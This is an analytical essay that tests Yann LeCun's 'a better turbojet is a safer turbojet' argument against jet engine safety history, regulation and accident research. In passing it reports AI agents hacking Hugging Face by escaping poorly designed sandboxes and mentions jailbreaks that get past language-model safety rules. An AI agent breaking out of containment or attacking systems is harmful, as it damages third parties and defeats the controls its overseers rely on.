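# The turbojet analogy: whether a more capable AI system is automatically a safer one

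## What LeCun claimed about turbojets and AI

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made the turbojet analogy, an argument about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), in several forms since 2023. In the best-known version, from March 2024, he said that a better jet engine is also a safer one and that the same holds for AI, so AI only needs to be improved and needs no separate safety provisions. LeCun uses "turbojet" loosely to mean an airliner's engine, but strictly the word refers to an early type of jet engine that gets all its thrust from its exhaust.

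LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural network technique behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn of AI's dangers, but LeCun is not worried "at all" about it wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In March 2024 he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He is now executive chairman of AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs and a professor at New York University, according to the author note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). AMI Labs works on the kind of system that LeCun expects to overtake today's chatbots, so he has a stake in the claim that such systems will be safe. While at Meta, he acknowledged in TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023) that his job influenced his opinions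 to some extent.

### The passage of March 2024

LeCun made the remark more than two hours into an interview with the podcast host Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He had just proposed building guardrails into AI systems, and Fridman asked whether these might have unintended consequences. LeCun agreed that the problem was not simple and said there would be no single solution and no mathematical proof that a system is safe. Engineers would add guardrails and correct them when a faulty one sometimes made the system do something unexpected. He called it ridiculous to think that getting this slightly wrong would kill everyone.

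LeCun then turned to jet engines, an analogy he said he had used many times. They are complex machines that run at very high temperatures, sometimes for 20 hours at a stretch, and two of them can carry an airliner halfway around the world. LeCun said this took decades of fine-tuning, not the discovery of a general principle of turbojet safety. He said that neither General Electric nor Snecma, a French engine maker, had a separate group specialising in turbojet safety. Engine design is all about safety, he argued, because "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet, so a more reliable one". He said the same is true of AI, which does not need specific provisions to make it safe. In his view, people need to make better AI systems, and these will be safe because their makers will have designed them to be more useful and more controllable.

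People often quote LeCun's slogan about the better turbojet without the reasoning behind it. He said that engine designers work on safety all the time, so a separate group would have nothing left to do. He did not say that safety comes about by itself while engineers work on something else.

### What "better" covers

Within a few sentences, LeCun moves from "better" to "safer" to "more reliable" to "more controllable". These are different properties, and much of the dispute is about how closely they are correlated.

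Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete. Reliability is how consistently it does what its makers specified. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, including harm from a system that works exactly as specified. A reliable system can therefore be unsafe. For example, a bomber's engine may run for years without a fault, which protects the crew but also helps the plane bomb a city. Controllability is how well people can direct, correct and stop the system. Alignment, which applies to AI, is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend.

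LeCun's turbojet passage concerns accidents, which are harms that nobody intended. Fridman next asked him about misuse, where a person uses the system to cause harm on purpose, and gave the example of a government that deploys a hugely persuasive AI as a weapon. LeCun did not use the turbojet analogy in his answer. He said that each person's own AI assistant would screen out the manipulation, much as a spam filter does with email.

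LeCun has himself described a security incident that resulted from a system doing as it was told. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the attack. LeCun told Forlini that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, for being leaky and horribly designed. If he is right, a better barrier around the agents would have prevented the incident, while better agents would not have. Such a barrier looks very much like a specific safety provision.

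### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the reasoning of March 2024 runs as follows.

1. Jet engines became extremely reliable through decades of refinement, without any general principle of turbojet safety.
2. Their makers did this without a separate turbojet safety group, because safety was what the whole design effort was about.
3. So a better jet engine is also a safer one.
4. AI resembles the jet engine in this respect.
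5. Engineers will design better AI systems to be more useful and more controllable.
6. Therefore better AI systems will be safe, and AI needs no specific safety provisions.

LeCun's conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the harms worth preventing are failures of the machine. When an engine breaks up in flight, it stops performing and endangers its passengers, so preventing that failure improves both performance and safety. If AI can also do serious harm while performing well, improving its performance does not reduce that harm and may increase it.

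"Specific provisions" is also a vague phrase. LeCun's example is a safety department inside a manufacturer. He can hardly have meant to exclude safety features inside the AI system, since he had recommended guardrails a minute earlier. The remaining possibility is law and regulation, which he discussed further at the AI for Good summit in July 2025. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world, while AI has little or no regulation. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun replied that the two were pretty much the same. He said that AI systems for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already have to go through careful testing and get a government agency's permission, while chatbots do not because their risk of major harm is small.

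That answer considerably narrows the conclusion. LeCun accepts safety rules specific to AI's use in medicine and cars, but objects to rules for AI as such. The answer also changes the grounds for the conclusion, since a chatbot would be exempt from regulation because it can do little damage, not because it is well made.

### Three ways to read "better is safer"

Suppose a company releases an AI system that writes much better software than its predecessor but is harder to stop once it has begun a task. Whether that system is a counterexample to LeCun's claim depends on what kind of claim he is making.

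The claim may be true by definition. If "better" already includes "safer", a system that is harder to stop is not a better system, whatever its software is like. LeCun's closing remark about systems designed to be more controllable suggests this reading. No evidence could then refute the claim, but it would also give no reason to expect that the systems companies build and sell as better will be safe. Nor would it show that safety needs no separate attention, because "make better AI" would just mean "make AI more capable and also make it safe".

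LeCun may instead be describing a causal tendency, where the work that makes a system better at its tasks also makes it less likely to do harm. The system that is hard to stop would then be an exception, and the question would be how common such exceptions are. LeCun offered a mechanism for this tendency in Seoul in October 2026. In remarks quoted by Nam (2026) in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he said that a system that acts has to be able to predict the consequences of its actions, because otherwise nobody could make sure that it will act safely or get the task done. The component that makes such predictions is called a world model. The mechanism is plausible because the same foresight serves both purposes, but it works only if the system uses that foresight to avoid harm, since a system with a harmful aim would also benefit from predicting the consequences of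 its actions.

On the weakest reading, LeCun is reporting a correlation. Over the decades jet engines got better and flying got safer, and perhaps successive AI systems show a similar pattern. Two trends can coincide because something else drives both, or because a separate effort drives one. Thompson's objection about regulation is an example. If inspectors, certification rules and accident investigators were partly responsible for making flying safer, an industry that improved its technology without similar oversight could not assume it would achieve the same safety record.

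Only a strong version of the causal reading supports the advice to build better systems and do nothing else for safety. If capable systems merely tended to be safer, separate measures could still be needed for the exceptions, particularly if those were the most harmful cases.

### Two companion arguments

LeCun has also used jets to make two other arguments that are easy to confuse with the turbojet claim. The timing argument is that restricting superhuman AI now is like restricting jet engines before anyone had invented them. The trial-and-error argument is that AI will become safe the way aircraft did, through the gradual correction of failures.

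A person can accept either of these and reject the turbojet claim. Someone might agree that it is too early for rules on superhuman AI and still want a dedicated safety group as soon as a workable design appears. Trial and error may depend on provisions that are unnecessary according to the turbojet claim, such as test programmes and independent accident investigations.

The main versions, in order of date:

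- April 2023. In an exchange on Twitter, LeCun compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He added the trial-and-error argument: mistakes might hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but would not wipe out humanity. The worst that could happen, in a line that commenters quote under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, was that nobody would find a good way to make such systems safe and so nobody would deploy them.
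- June 2023. The year became 1930. Asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, LeCun told the BBC, since neither had been invented at the time of asking. TechSpot, which reported the remarks, also has him saying that if people realise something is not safe, they just don't build it.
- 2023, the TIME interview. This is the fullest statement of the trial-and-error argument. LeCun likened the fear of a sudden AI takeover to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people in it and hope. Nobody would do that, and it took decades of careful engineering to make airliners as safe as they are. TIME's editors inserted a note that this process had cost thousands of passengers their lives.
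- March 2024. The turbojet claim proper, on Fridman's podcast.
- July 2025. At the AI for Good summit LeCun put a rough number on the comparison. An AI system would be about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as the next jetliner one boards is to blow up.
- June 2026. LeCun took up the comparison again in a reply to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama.
- October 2026. In Seoul he called AI development safer than building jets, on a condition.

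LeCun compares AI to a different stage of aviation history in each version of the analogy. In his argument about timing, the stage is 1920 or 1930, before turbojets existed. In the TIME interview, it is a prototype awaiting test flights. In the turbojet claim, it is a modern twin-engined airliner after decades of refinement. These comparisons are consistent if LeCun is forecasting how AI will develop. But the safety record comes entirely from the last stage, and he told TIME that engineers had not even begun to solve the safety problem for superintelligent AI because they lacked a good design to work on.

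### Which AI systems the claim is about

LeCun exempts large language models (LLMs) from his claim, though they are what most people now mean by AI. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and use tools. Less than a minute before the turbojet passage, LeCun brought up the complaint that LLMs are not controllable and agreed with it.

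He has in mind what he calls objective-driven AI, a proposed design that chooses its actions by minimising a task cost while respecting guardrails, which are built-in conditions that every chosen action must satisfy. His examples include obeying humans and, within limits, not obeying them when that would hurt other humans. In a Paris talk excerpted in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, he asked for systems that are controllable and safe by design rather than by fine-tuning, the method used for LLMs. Fine-tuning is additional training on selected examples. LeCun and Manyika explain that he distrusts it because developers can fine-tune a model on the common questions, but possible questions are infinite, and on some unusual one a system that looked amazingly smart suddenly produces nonsense.

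No working version of this design existed when LeCun made the turbojet claim. He told Fridman that getting all its parts to work together would take at least a decade and probably much more. At the 2025 summit he was somewhat more hopeful, but still thought it would take at least five years just to be on a good path to human-level intelligence. He called the architecture safe by construction there, but said at almost the same time that designing or training the objectives and guardrails was not a solved problem, according to Digital Watch.

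LeCun's claim is a prediction about machines that nobody has built. His view of LLMs counts against the broader claim that more capable AI is automatically safer, because they have become far more capable and he does not think this has made them controllable. He says today's systems need no special rules because they are too limited to do major harm, which is a different argument.

### Seoul, October 2026

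Heads of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had been raising fears of losing control of AI, and there was talk of slowing its development. LeCun opposed a slowdown at the Global AI Leaders Seoul Dialogue on 12 October 2026. He called the idea of AI conquering the world science fiction and said no all-powerful system would suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually and in many fields. He again compared AI to jets, saying that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided that people set proper safety standards, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

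LeCun's condition that AI is safe given proper safety standards seems to conflict with what he told Fridman, because it means AI needs those standards, and a safety standard is ordinarily understood as a specific provision. Translation may explain some of the conflict. The Korean term, *anjeon gijun*, can also mean safety criteria, and LeCun may have been thinking of the guardrails inside his proposed design, where every action has to pass a check. Timing is another way to reconcile the statements. In an earlier post, he wrote that with every new technology, engineers make a prototype, try it on a small scale, fix the problems and deploy it more widely, at which point governments regulate it and establish safety standards. On that account, he objects to standards only when they come too early. This timing argument is coherent, but it gives up the idea that better systems make standards unnecessary.

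Reports of the day also differ on how far LeCun said developers can control LLMs. In 박's account, he said developers can fine-tune these models not to give dangerous answers. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026) says he conceded that users can jailbreak LLMs, using specially written prompts to get past their safety rules, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain them completely. Both can be true if fine-tuning helps but doesn't guarantee safety. LeCun attributed recent AI-related cyberattacks on South Korean financial firms to flawed sandboxes and to companies that deployed agents without enough security expertise. He said future objective-driven systems would weigh safety constraints before they act. He admitted that building them would not be simple, but said engineers could solve the problem.

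## How jet engines became reliable

LeCun is right that decades of refinement made jet engines extremely reliable. His point that their makers had no separate safety group is much weaker, because regulators, accident investigators and airlines did a great deal of work on engine safety over the same decades. Some of that work was meant only to stop a broken engine from killing people.

### How a jet engine works and fails

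A turbojet draws in air at the front and squeezes it with a compressor, a series of spinning discs with blades around their rims. Fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas rushes through a turbine, another set of bladed discs, which drives the compressor through a shaft. The gas then leaves through a nozzle at the back and pushes the aircraft forward. Modern airliners use a turbofan, in which the turbine also turns a large fan at the front. In a high-bypass turbofan, most of the fan's air flows around the hot core instead of through it. This saves fuel because it takes less energy to produce the same thrust by moving a lot of air slowly than by moving a little air fast.

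The blades are under enormous load, and one with a small crack may snap off at full speed. The casing should catch it. If pieces get through, engineers call the failure uncontained. A disc burst is rarer and worse, because a piece of disc carries far more energy than a blade, and no casing light enough to fly can reliably stop it. Birds can break fan blades, and a flock can strike every engine at once. Leaking fuel or oil may catch fire on hot metal. An engine can also lose thrust without anything breaking, if the fuel runs out or the airflow through the compressor breaks down. Such a breakdown, called a surge, can sound like a shotgun fired ten feet away, according to *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (Sallee and Gibbons, 1998), a joint study by the American and European aerospace industries.

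The *3rd Technical Report On Propulsion System and Auxiliary Power Unit* (2017), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the manufacturers' trade group, the Aerospace Industries Association, lists 93 uncontained failures of high-bypass engines on Western-built airliners from 2001 to 2012. Of the 58 that involved blades, only 2 had consequences for the aircraft that were serious or worse, compared with 6 of the 16 disc bursts. Most engine trouble is far milder. Australian turbofan aircraft had one engine-related incident per 20,000 flight hours, and the ATSB, the country's transport accident investigator, found that 98% of these carried little or no risk of an accident.

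### From 25 hours to a million

The first turbojet in operational use, the German Junkers Jumo 004 of the Second World War, usually lasted 10 to 25 hours. Germany was short of the metals that make steel heat-resistant, so Junkers built many of the hottest parts from ordinary steel with an aluminium coating.

Engineers now judge reliability mainly by the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of times per 1,000 hours of running that an engine stops in the air or the crew has to stop it. In the 1960s the rate was about 0.4, so every engine failed roughly once a year, according to SKYbrary's *Engine Failure During Takeoff*. AirlineRatings, a consumer website, gives 0.9 for early jet engines and 0.001 for the GE90, which General Electric built for the Boeing 777. Until 1985 the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine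 Airplanes* (2007), but rates then fell to 0.01 or lower. CFM International's *That's not something you see every day* puts the CFM56-7B, which powers many Boeing 737s, at 0.002.

| Period or engine | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Hours per shutdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early jet engines | 0.9 | about 1,100 | AirlineRatings |
| 1960s | 0.4 | 2,500 | SKYbrary |
| Best rate the FAA thought possible before 1985 | 0.02 | 50,000 | FAA |
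| Mid-2000s | 0.01 or lower | 100,000 or more | FAA |
| CFM56-7B | 0.002 | 500,000 | CFM International |
| GE90 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | AirlineRatings |

Engines in general have become at least forty times more reliable since the 1960s, and the best have become several hundred times more reliable. The figures behind these estimates are not strictly comparable, and manufacturers like to advertise their best engines, but the improvement is so large that these problems hardly affect the conclusion.

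LeCun can also point out that engineers gained this reliability without giving up power. The Jumo produced about 2,000 pounds of thrust, while the GE90 has reached 127,000 in tests. Fuel economy and service life improved over the same period. According to GE Aerospace, engines in the CFM56 family now stay on the wing more than twice as long as in 1990, and some have run for over 30,000 hours before their first workshop visit. CFM is a joint company of GE and Snecma, the two manufacturers LeCun named.

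Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to improve these qualities together. When a blade cracks early, the airline has to pay for a repair and cancel several flights, so an engine with blades made of a stronger alloy is easier to sell.

The failure counts from 2001 to 2012 show the same trend. First-generation high-bypass engines, from around 1970, made 1.8% of the flights but had 36.6% of the uncontained failures. Their rate per flight was about 31 times that of the second generation. Some of the gap must come from age, since the older engines were worn by then. Many of them also flew on aircraft with three or four engines, where each flight has more engines that can fail. The third and fourth generations did only slightly better than the second, but they had three uncontained failures between them, too few to show a trend.

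### Crossing oceans on two engines

For decades, the FAA required twin-engined airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine. It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985, so that twins could fly from the United States to Europe, and 180 minutes in 1988. The FAA calls flights beyond the 60-minute limit extended operations, or ETOPS. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, DeSantis's study of how the rules improved both safety and economics, takes its title from another expansion of the acronym used in aviation.

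Permission depends on the shutdown rate of every engine of that type in service worldwide, averaged over 12 months. The FAA normally expects the engines to have run for at least 250,000 hours first. The rate must be no higher than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 for anything longer. If the rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer must also show which corrections will bring it down to 0.02.

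Making each engine 20 times more reliable makes a double failure on a twin-engine jet about 400 times less likely. As a rough example, suppose a twin makes a ten-hour flight with engines from the 1960s, at 0.4 shutdowns per 1,000 hours. The chance that one of them fails is about 0.8%. If the crew then needs three hours to reach an airport, the chance that the other engine fails on the way is about 0.12%. That works out to one double failure in roughly 100,000 flights. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, it would be one in about 40 million.

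This works only if the two failures are independent, and in practice they often aren't. The FAA and Aerospace Industries Association counted 42 engine-related events in their two most severe categories on high-bypass aircraft from 2001 to 2012, or about one in 7.5 million flights. In 15 of these, more than one engine lost power for reasons unrelated to fuel. Birds caused four of the 15, and other environmental conditions caused four more. In another four of the 42, the aircraft ran out of fuel or the crew mismanaged it. Only three of the 42 were uncontained failures.

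ETOPS has rules for dangers that a more reliable engine cannot remove. In 1983 a twin-engined airliner had to land without power in North America because ground staff had loaded too little fuel. The FAA now requires a low-fuel warning while there is still enough to divert. It also requires cargo-hold fire suppression that lasts for the longest permitted diversion, and enough fuel to reach an airport at low altitude if the cabin loses pressure.

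### Who deserves the credit?

The FAA says its ETOPS requirements "contributed greatly" to engine reliability because manufacturers improved their designs and maintenance programmes to keep the worldwide shutdown rate below the ETOPS maximum. But the FAA was judging its own programme, and the timing supports LeCun's view. Most of the improvement since the 1960s came before 1985, by which time the shutdown rate had fallen from about 0.4 to somewhere near 0.02. ETOPS cannot explain that earlier improvement, although engine certification, which is older, may have helped.

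Manufacturers have also made engines more reliable than the rules required. In 1997 Pratt & Whitney was making around 100 modifications to its PW4000 engine to correct reliability problems. The aviation journalist Guy Norris reported that the engine's shutdown rate fell from 0.014 to 0.008 between January and August. (He printed these figures as percentages, but they fit the usual measure of shutdowns per 1,000 hours.) The January rate already met the standard for 180 minutes.

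ETOPS also made safer engines more valuable to airlines. A twin-engine aircraft is cheaper to run than one with three or four engines, so permission to fly it across an ocean is worth a lot of money, and the FAA granted that permission only for engines with a proven record. In this case, a regulator strengthened the link between better and safer, which LeCun treats as a natural result of good engineering.

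### Pilots who had never seen a failure

More reliable engines did not reduce every kind of engine-related accident equally. Sallee and Gibbons studied cases where one engine had a fault that should have been harmless and the pilots responded wrongly. Engine shutdown rates had fallen greatly over the previous 20 years, but the rate of these accidents per flight had stayed about the same. Worldwide, there were around three a year on ordinary flights and two more in training. This combination of a fault and a wrong response had become the largest cause of engine-related accidents, accounting for a quarter of those that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft.

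In 27 of the 79 such accidents and incidents the study examined on turbofan aircraft between 1959 and 1996, the crew made the basic mistake of shutting down or throttling back a working engine. If faults become much rarer but accidents do not, pilots must be mishandling a larger share of the faults. The study attributed this to reliable engines, which had left many crews with little or no experience of a real failure, and to simulators that often reproduced the noise and vibration badly. SKYbrary's *Airplane Turbofan Engine Operation and Malfunctions*, a training text for pilots, also notes that failures are rare and tries to make up for pilots' lack of experience with them.

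So improving a machine can make the people around it less able to cope when it fails. The study recommended better training and more realistic simulators, which prepare people for failures but don't improve the engine itself.

### Tests that an engine must pass

Before airlines can use a new engine, its manufacturer has to show that it meets the certification rules. In the United States these are the FAA's *14 CFR Part 33*, and the European equivalent, CS-E, is very similar. Part 33 covers endurance, vibration and overheating, which any buyer would care about, but also how an engine behaves when it is failing or taking in something it should not. In one such test, according to AirlineRatings, the engine has to keep running while engineers pour in 4.5 tons of water a minute.

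Three of the requirements bear most directly on LeCun's claim.

**Safety analysis.** Under section 33.75, the manufacturer has to work out the consequences of each likely failure and show that the most hazardous ones will occur at most about once per ten million hours of engine flight. These consequences include an uncontrolled fire, the escape of heavy fragments, and a complete inability to shut the engine down.

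To test blade containment, the manufacturer runs the engine at its maximum permitted speed and deliberately breaks off the most critical fan or compressor blade. The FAA's *Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests* requires the engine to contain the damage for at least 15 seconds, unless it shuts itself down sooner, without catching fire or tearing loose from its mountings. A similar requirement applies to turbine blades.

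An engine that sucks in a single large bird may stop but must not become dangerous. If it sucks in several smaller birds, it must keep producing at least 75% of its thrust, because the plane's other engines may have hit the same flock.

Blade containment is the hardest of these to reconcile with the turbojet claim. A casing strong enough to catch a fan blade is heavy, and it doesn't improve thrust or fuel economy. It also doesn't make a blade less likely to break. Its only purpose is to protect people after the engine has failed, and a manufacturer that cared only about performance would make it thinner. LeCun could say that a properly designed engine includes such a casing, but that would make his claim true by definition.

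### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, the fan disc of the tail engine burst on a United Airlines DC-10 flying over Iowa. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft crashed while trying to land. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*. The NTSB investigates accidents in the United States and is independent of the FAA.

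Investigators traced the burst to a flaw in the metal of the disc, which GE had made. A fatigue crack had grown from the flaw over 17 years, and United's inspectors had missed it. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that inspection and quality control at United's engine workshop took too little account of human limitations. GE could have prevented the accident by making a sounder disc, United by finding the crack, and the aircraft's designers by arranging the hydraulics so that one burst could not disable all three systems.

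The changes that followed dealt with each of these problems. The FAA had DC-10s fitted with a valve to save one hydraulic system if fragments hit the tail again. It also set up a team to review how manufacturers made and inspected titanium discs. Manufacturers already had to limit the number of flights a disc could make, after which the airline scrapped it even if it looked sound. But they calculated the limit assuming the disc was flawless when new. Industry and regulators spent the 1990s developing ways to estimate the risk from hidden flaws, and the FAA issued guidance in 2001. The FAA (2006) edition of Part 33 had no section on life-limited parts, but in 2007 the FAA added section 33.70, which requires manufacturers to allow for flaws from production, maintenance and use.

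The binding rule came 18 years after the crash, and a similar accident happened in between. In 1996 a fan hub burst on a Delta Air Lines jet during take-off from Pensacola, Florida, and killed two passengers. Drilling during manufacture had damaged the hub, and Delta's inspectors had missed the resulting crack. In its report on the accident, the NTSB reviewed the recommendations it had made after United 232.

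LeCun is right that jet engines became reliable through gradual refinement, without a general principle of turbojet safety. But the people refining them included independent investigators and a regulator that could compel airlines and manufacturers to act. GE had strong commercial reasons to make good discs before 1989, and this disc still failed.

### Did manufacturers have safety groups?

Four people from GE and two from Snecma (now Safran Aircraft Engines) contributed to the study by Sallee and Gibbons, so by the 1990s both companies had staff working on engine accidents as a subject in its own right. That does not prove LeCun wrong, because both companies could have done this work without a separate department for it.

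The law now requires something close to one. In April 2024, a month after the interview, the FAA published *Safety Management Systems* (2024), a rule that requires many manufacturers to have a safety management system, as airlines already had to. This is a formal process for finding hazards, judging the risks and checking that the remedies work, and a named executive has to answer for it. Congress had demanded the change after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The rule brings the United States into line with an international standard for organisations that design or make aircraft, engines or propellers, according to *FAA 14 CFR Part 5 Overview* (Alberts, 2024). European law, which covers Safran, has a similar requirement. It had also long required companies that design engines to have their proofs of compliance checked independently within the company.

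LeCun's best reply is that a safety management system is a way of running the whole company. It refers hazards back to the engineers who design the parts, so safety work remains part of design. The rules often leave the method to the engineers. FAA's *Turbine Engine Rotor Blade Containment/Durability* (1990) describes acceptable ways to meet the containment requirement but allows others. The FAA has also noted that manufacturers acted voluntarily on lessons from past failures, and that older products account for most of the safety events. A manufacturer that handed safety to a small separate office and let everyone else ignore it would probably build worse engines.

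This is a good defence of what LeCun said about departments. It gives much weaker support to his conclusion that AI needs no specific provisions, because the safety work inside engine companies consists largely of such provisions. Engineers break off a blade at full speed, set a service life for each disc and calculate how often an engine might catch fire, and these tasks are still necessary when the design department does them.

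### Hotter engines and the geared turbofan

Jet engines' performance and reliability rose together over decades, but a new engine may improve one and worsen the other. A turbine gets more work out of its fuel when the gas is hotter. Manufacturers have therefore raised the gas temperature above the melting point of the turbine blades, which don't melt because cooler air flows through and over them. The blades tend to wear out faster when the engine runs hotter.

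Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan, which entered service in 2016, has a gearbox that lets the fan turn more slowly than the turbine driving it. The company promised that the engine would burn about 16% less fuel than the previous generation, and many newer single-aisle airliners use it. Airlines then found that some of its hot parts wore out much sooner than expected. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney's parent company, RTX, disclosed a separate problem with contaminants in the metal powder used for turbine discs, as Defense Daily's *RTX Bounces Back With Strong Third Quarter* recounts. A contaminant can start a crack, much as the flaw in the United disc did. The company recalled hundreds of engines for inspection, and airlines had to ground hundreds of aircraft while they waited for workshops and parts.

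The contamination was a manufacturing fault, so it doesn't show that making an engine more efficient makes it less durable. The early wear is better evidence, and Pratt & Whitney is not the only company to have had that problem. GE Aerospace (2025) says it is still investing in the durability of the LEAP, the geared turbofan's main rival, which it makes with Safran.

Groundings linked to the geared turbofan fell by 25% in the first half of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026). Air New Zealand, which at one point had up to 20% of its fleet grounded by engine problems, expected to need another 12 to 18 months to shed the extra leases and related costs. At six large US airline operations, spending on engine work rose by about 68% between 2019 and 2025, while hours flown rose by about 10%. The spending figures cover all engine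 types and do not show why spending rose, though older aircraft staying in service may be part of the reason.

Even so, early wear mainly costs airlines money, as long as inspectors catch it in time. The recall protected passengers by taking engines out of use, at great expense to airlines that had bought them to save money. Pratt & Whitney expects regulators to approve improved hot parts around the end of 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Pratt & Whitney Says GTF Upgrade Kit On Track For 2027 Rollout* (2026). If these parts last as long as the company hopes, the trend LeCun describes will resume after about a decade in which many airlines' engines were more efficient but spent more time in the workshop.

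## Whether "better" already means "safer"

The geared turbofan burned less fuel than its predecessors but spent more time in the workshop. An engineer who cares about efficiency and an airline with grounded aircraft could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether it was a better engine. LeCun's claim about AI is ambiguous in the same way, because he did not say what a better AI system is better at.

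He raised this difficulty himself a few minutes before the turbojet passage in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, when he said that nobody can measure intelligence with a single number. He called it a collection of skills and an ability to acquire new ones, and said that orangutans are smarter than humans in some ways. If he is right, AI systems don't improve along a single scale, and control might be one of the things that doesn't improve.

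### The dilemma

If "better" includes "more controllable", as LeCun's wording suggests, the AI system that writes better software than its predecessor but is harder to stop is not a counterexample to his claim. But the claim is then nearly true by definition, and it doesn't explain where control comes from. Locksmiths likewise have to study how burglars pick locks, even though a good lock is secure by definition.

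If "better" only means "more capable", this system is evidence against the claim. LeCun can't defend the claim by pointing out that engineers will design AI to be controllable, because he says nobody needs to do that work separately.

The argument looks stronger than it is when "better" changes meaning halfway through. A better system is obviously safer if safety is part of being better. It is also fairly obvious that companies will keep building better systems, if "better" means more capable. But it follows that companies will build safer systems only if "better" means the same thing in both claims.

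LeCun's argument is strongest if customers decide what "better" means. People buy machines to get things done, and a machine that ignores instructions is little use to them, so companies would have to improve capability and control together or lose sales. LeCun told Fridman that there are all kinds of incentives to make AI systems submissive to humans. This version of the argument doesn't depend on a definition, and jet engines are good evidence for it, since airlines wanted both power and dependability and got them.

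But customers can only reward what they notice. An airline notices an engine that stops every thousand hours, but United Airlines missed the flaw in an engine disc that flew for 17 years before it burst. Customers also pay for benefits to themselves, and a product may harm people who aren't its customers. So the market gives companies a strong reason to prevent frequent failures that annoy the buyer, but a weaker one to prevent rare failures or harm to strangers, which are mainly what people fear from advanced AI.

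### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

LeCun explained "safer" as "more reliable". Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, regards equating the two as one of the most widespread errors in engineering. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that a system can meet its specified requirements every time and still cause an accident, and that it can be safe without being reliable.

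NASA's Mars Polar Lander was reliable in this sense and still crashed. As the spacecraft descended towards Mars in 1999, it unfolded its landing legs, and the movement produced brief false signals, which engineers expected from working legs. The software was designed to switch off the engines when a signal from the legs indicated a landing, so it switched them off while the lander was still in the air. The designers had overlooked how the legs and software would interact. Every part had met its requirements, and more reliable legs or software would have done the same thing again.

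A chemical plant can also be both reliable and unsafe. It may satisfy its customers by delivering its product on schedule for years while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

Fail-safe machines, by contrast, can be unreliable but safe. Many trains have brakes that come on automatically when the air pipe leaks, so a train with a bad pipe will keep stopping and arrive late, but it won't run away. People can be unreliable and safe too. Leveson mentions operators who prevented accidents by ignoring their written procedures, while the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, made things worse by following their training.

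Improving reliability can sometimes make accidents worse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but the pressure inside may be higher when it does, in which case the burst does more damage. Whether the stronger tank is safer depends on both how often it bursts and how much harm each burst does.

Leveson explains such conflicts by separating a system's mission from the constraints on how it may carry out that mission. The chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and not poisoning people is a constraint. A feature that serves the mission can violate a constraint. The British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* was better at loading cars because its car deck had no dividing walls, so vehicles could drive on and off easily. In 1987 it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the deck and, with no walls to stop it, ran to one side as the ship turned.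 The ferry capsized, and 193 people died.

Jet engines are an unusually favourable example for LeCun because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A train or a lift that halts has usually reached a safe state, but an aircraft that loses its engines is in serious trouble. Continuing to run is most of what passengers need from an engine, so reliability and safety are closer together in engines than in most machines. (They are still not identical, which is why certification also covers what happens after a blade breaks.)

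Many AI systems are more like the train. An AI agent that stops and asks a person whenever it is unsure will finish fewer tasks and annoy its users, but it will do less damage when it has misunderstood them. Training the agent to continue without asking makes it more useful on most days but removes a safeguard. For an AI system that controls something in motion, such as a car on a motorway, stopping may itself be dangerous, so the jet engine is the better comparison.

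Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that safety and performance often conflict unless safety is the organisation's main purpose. They were criticising researchers who had studied places such as aircraft carriers and concluded that an organisation can put both first. In peacetime, a carrier flies mainly for training and can cancel a flight in bad weather without losing much, but in war it has other priorities. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA managers said safety came first, but the agency gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline for the International Space Station.

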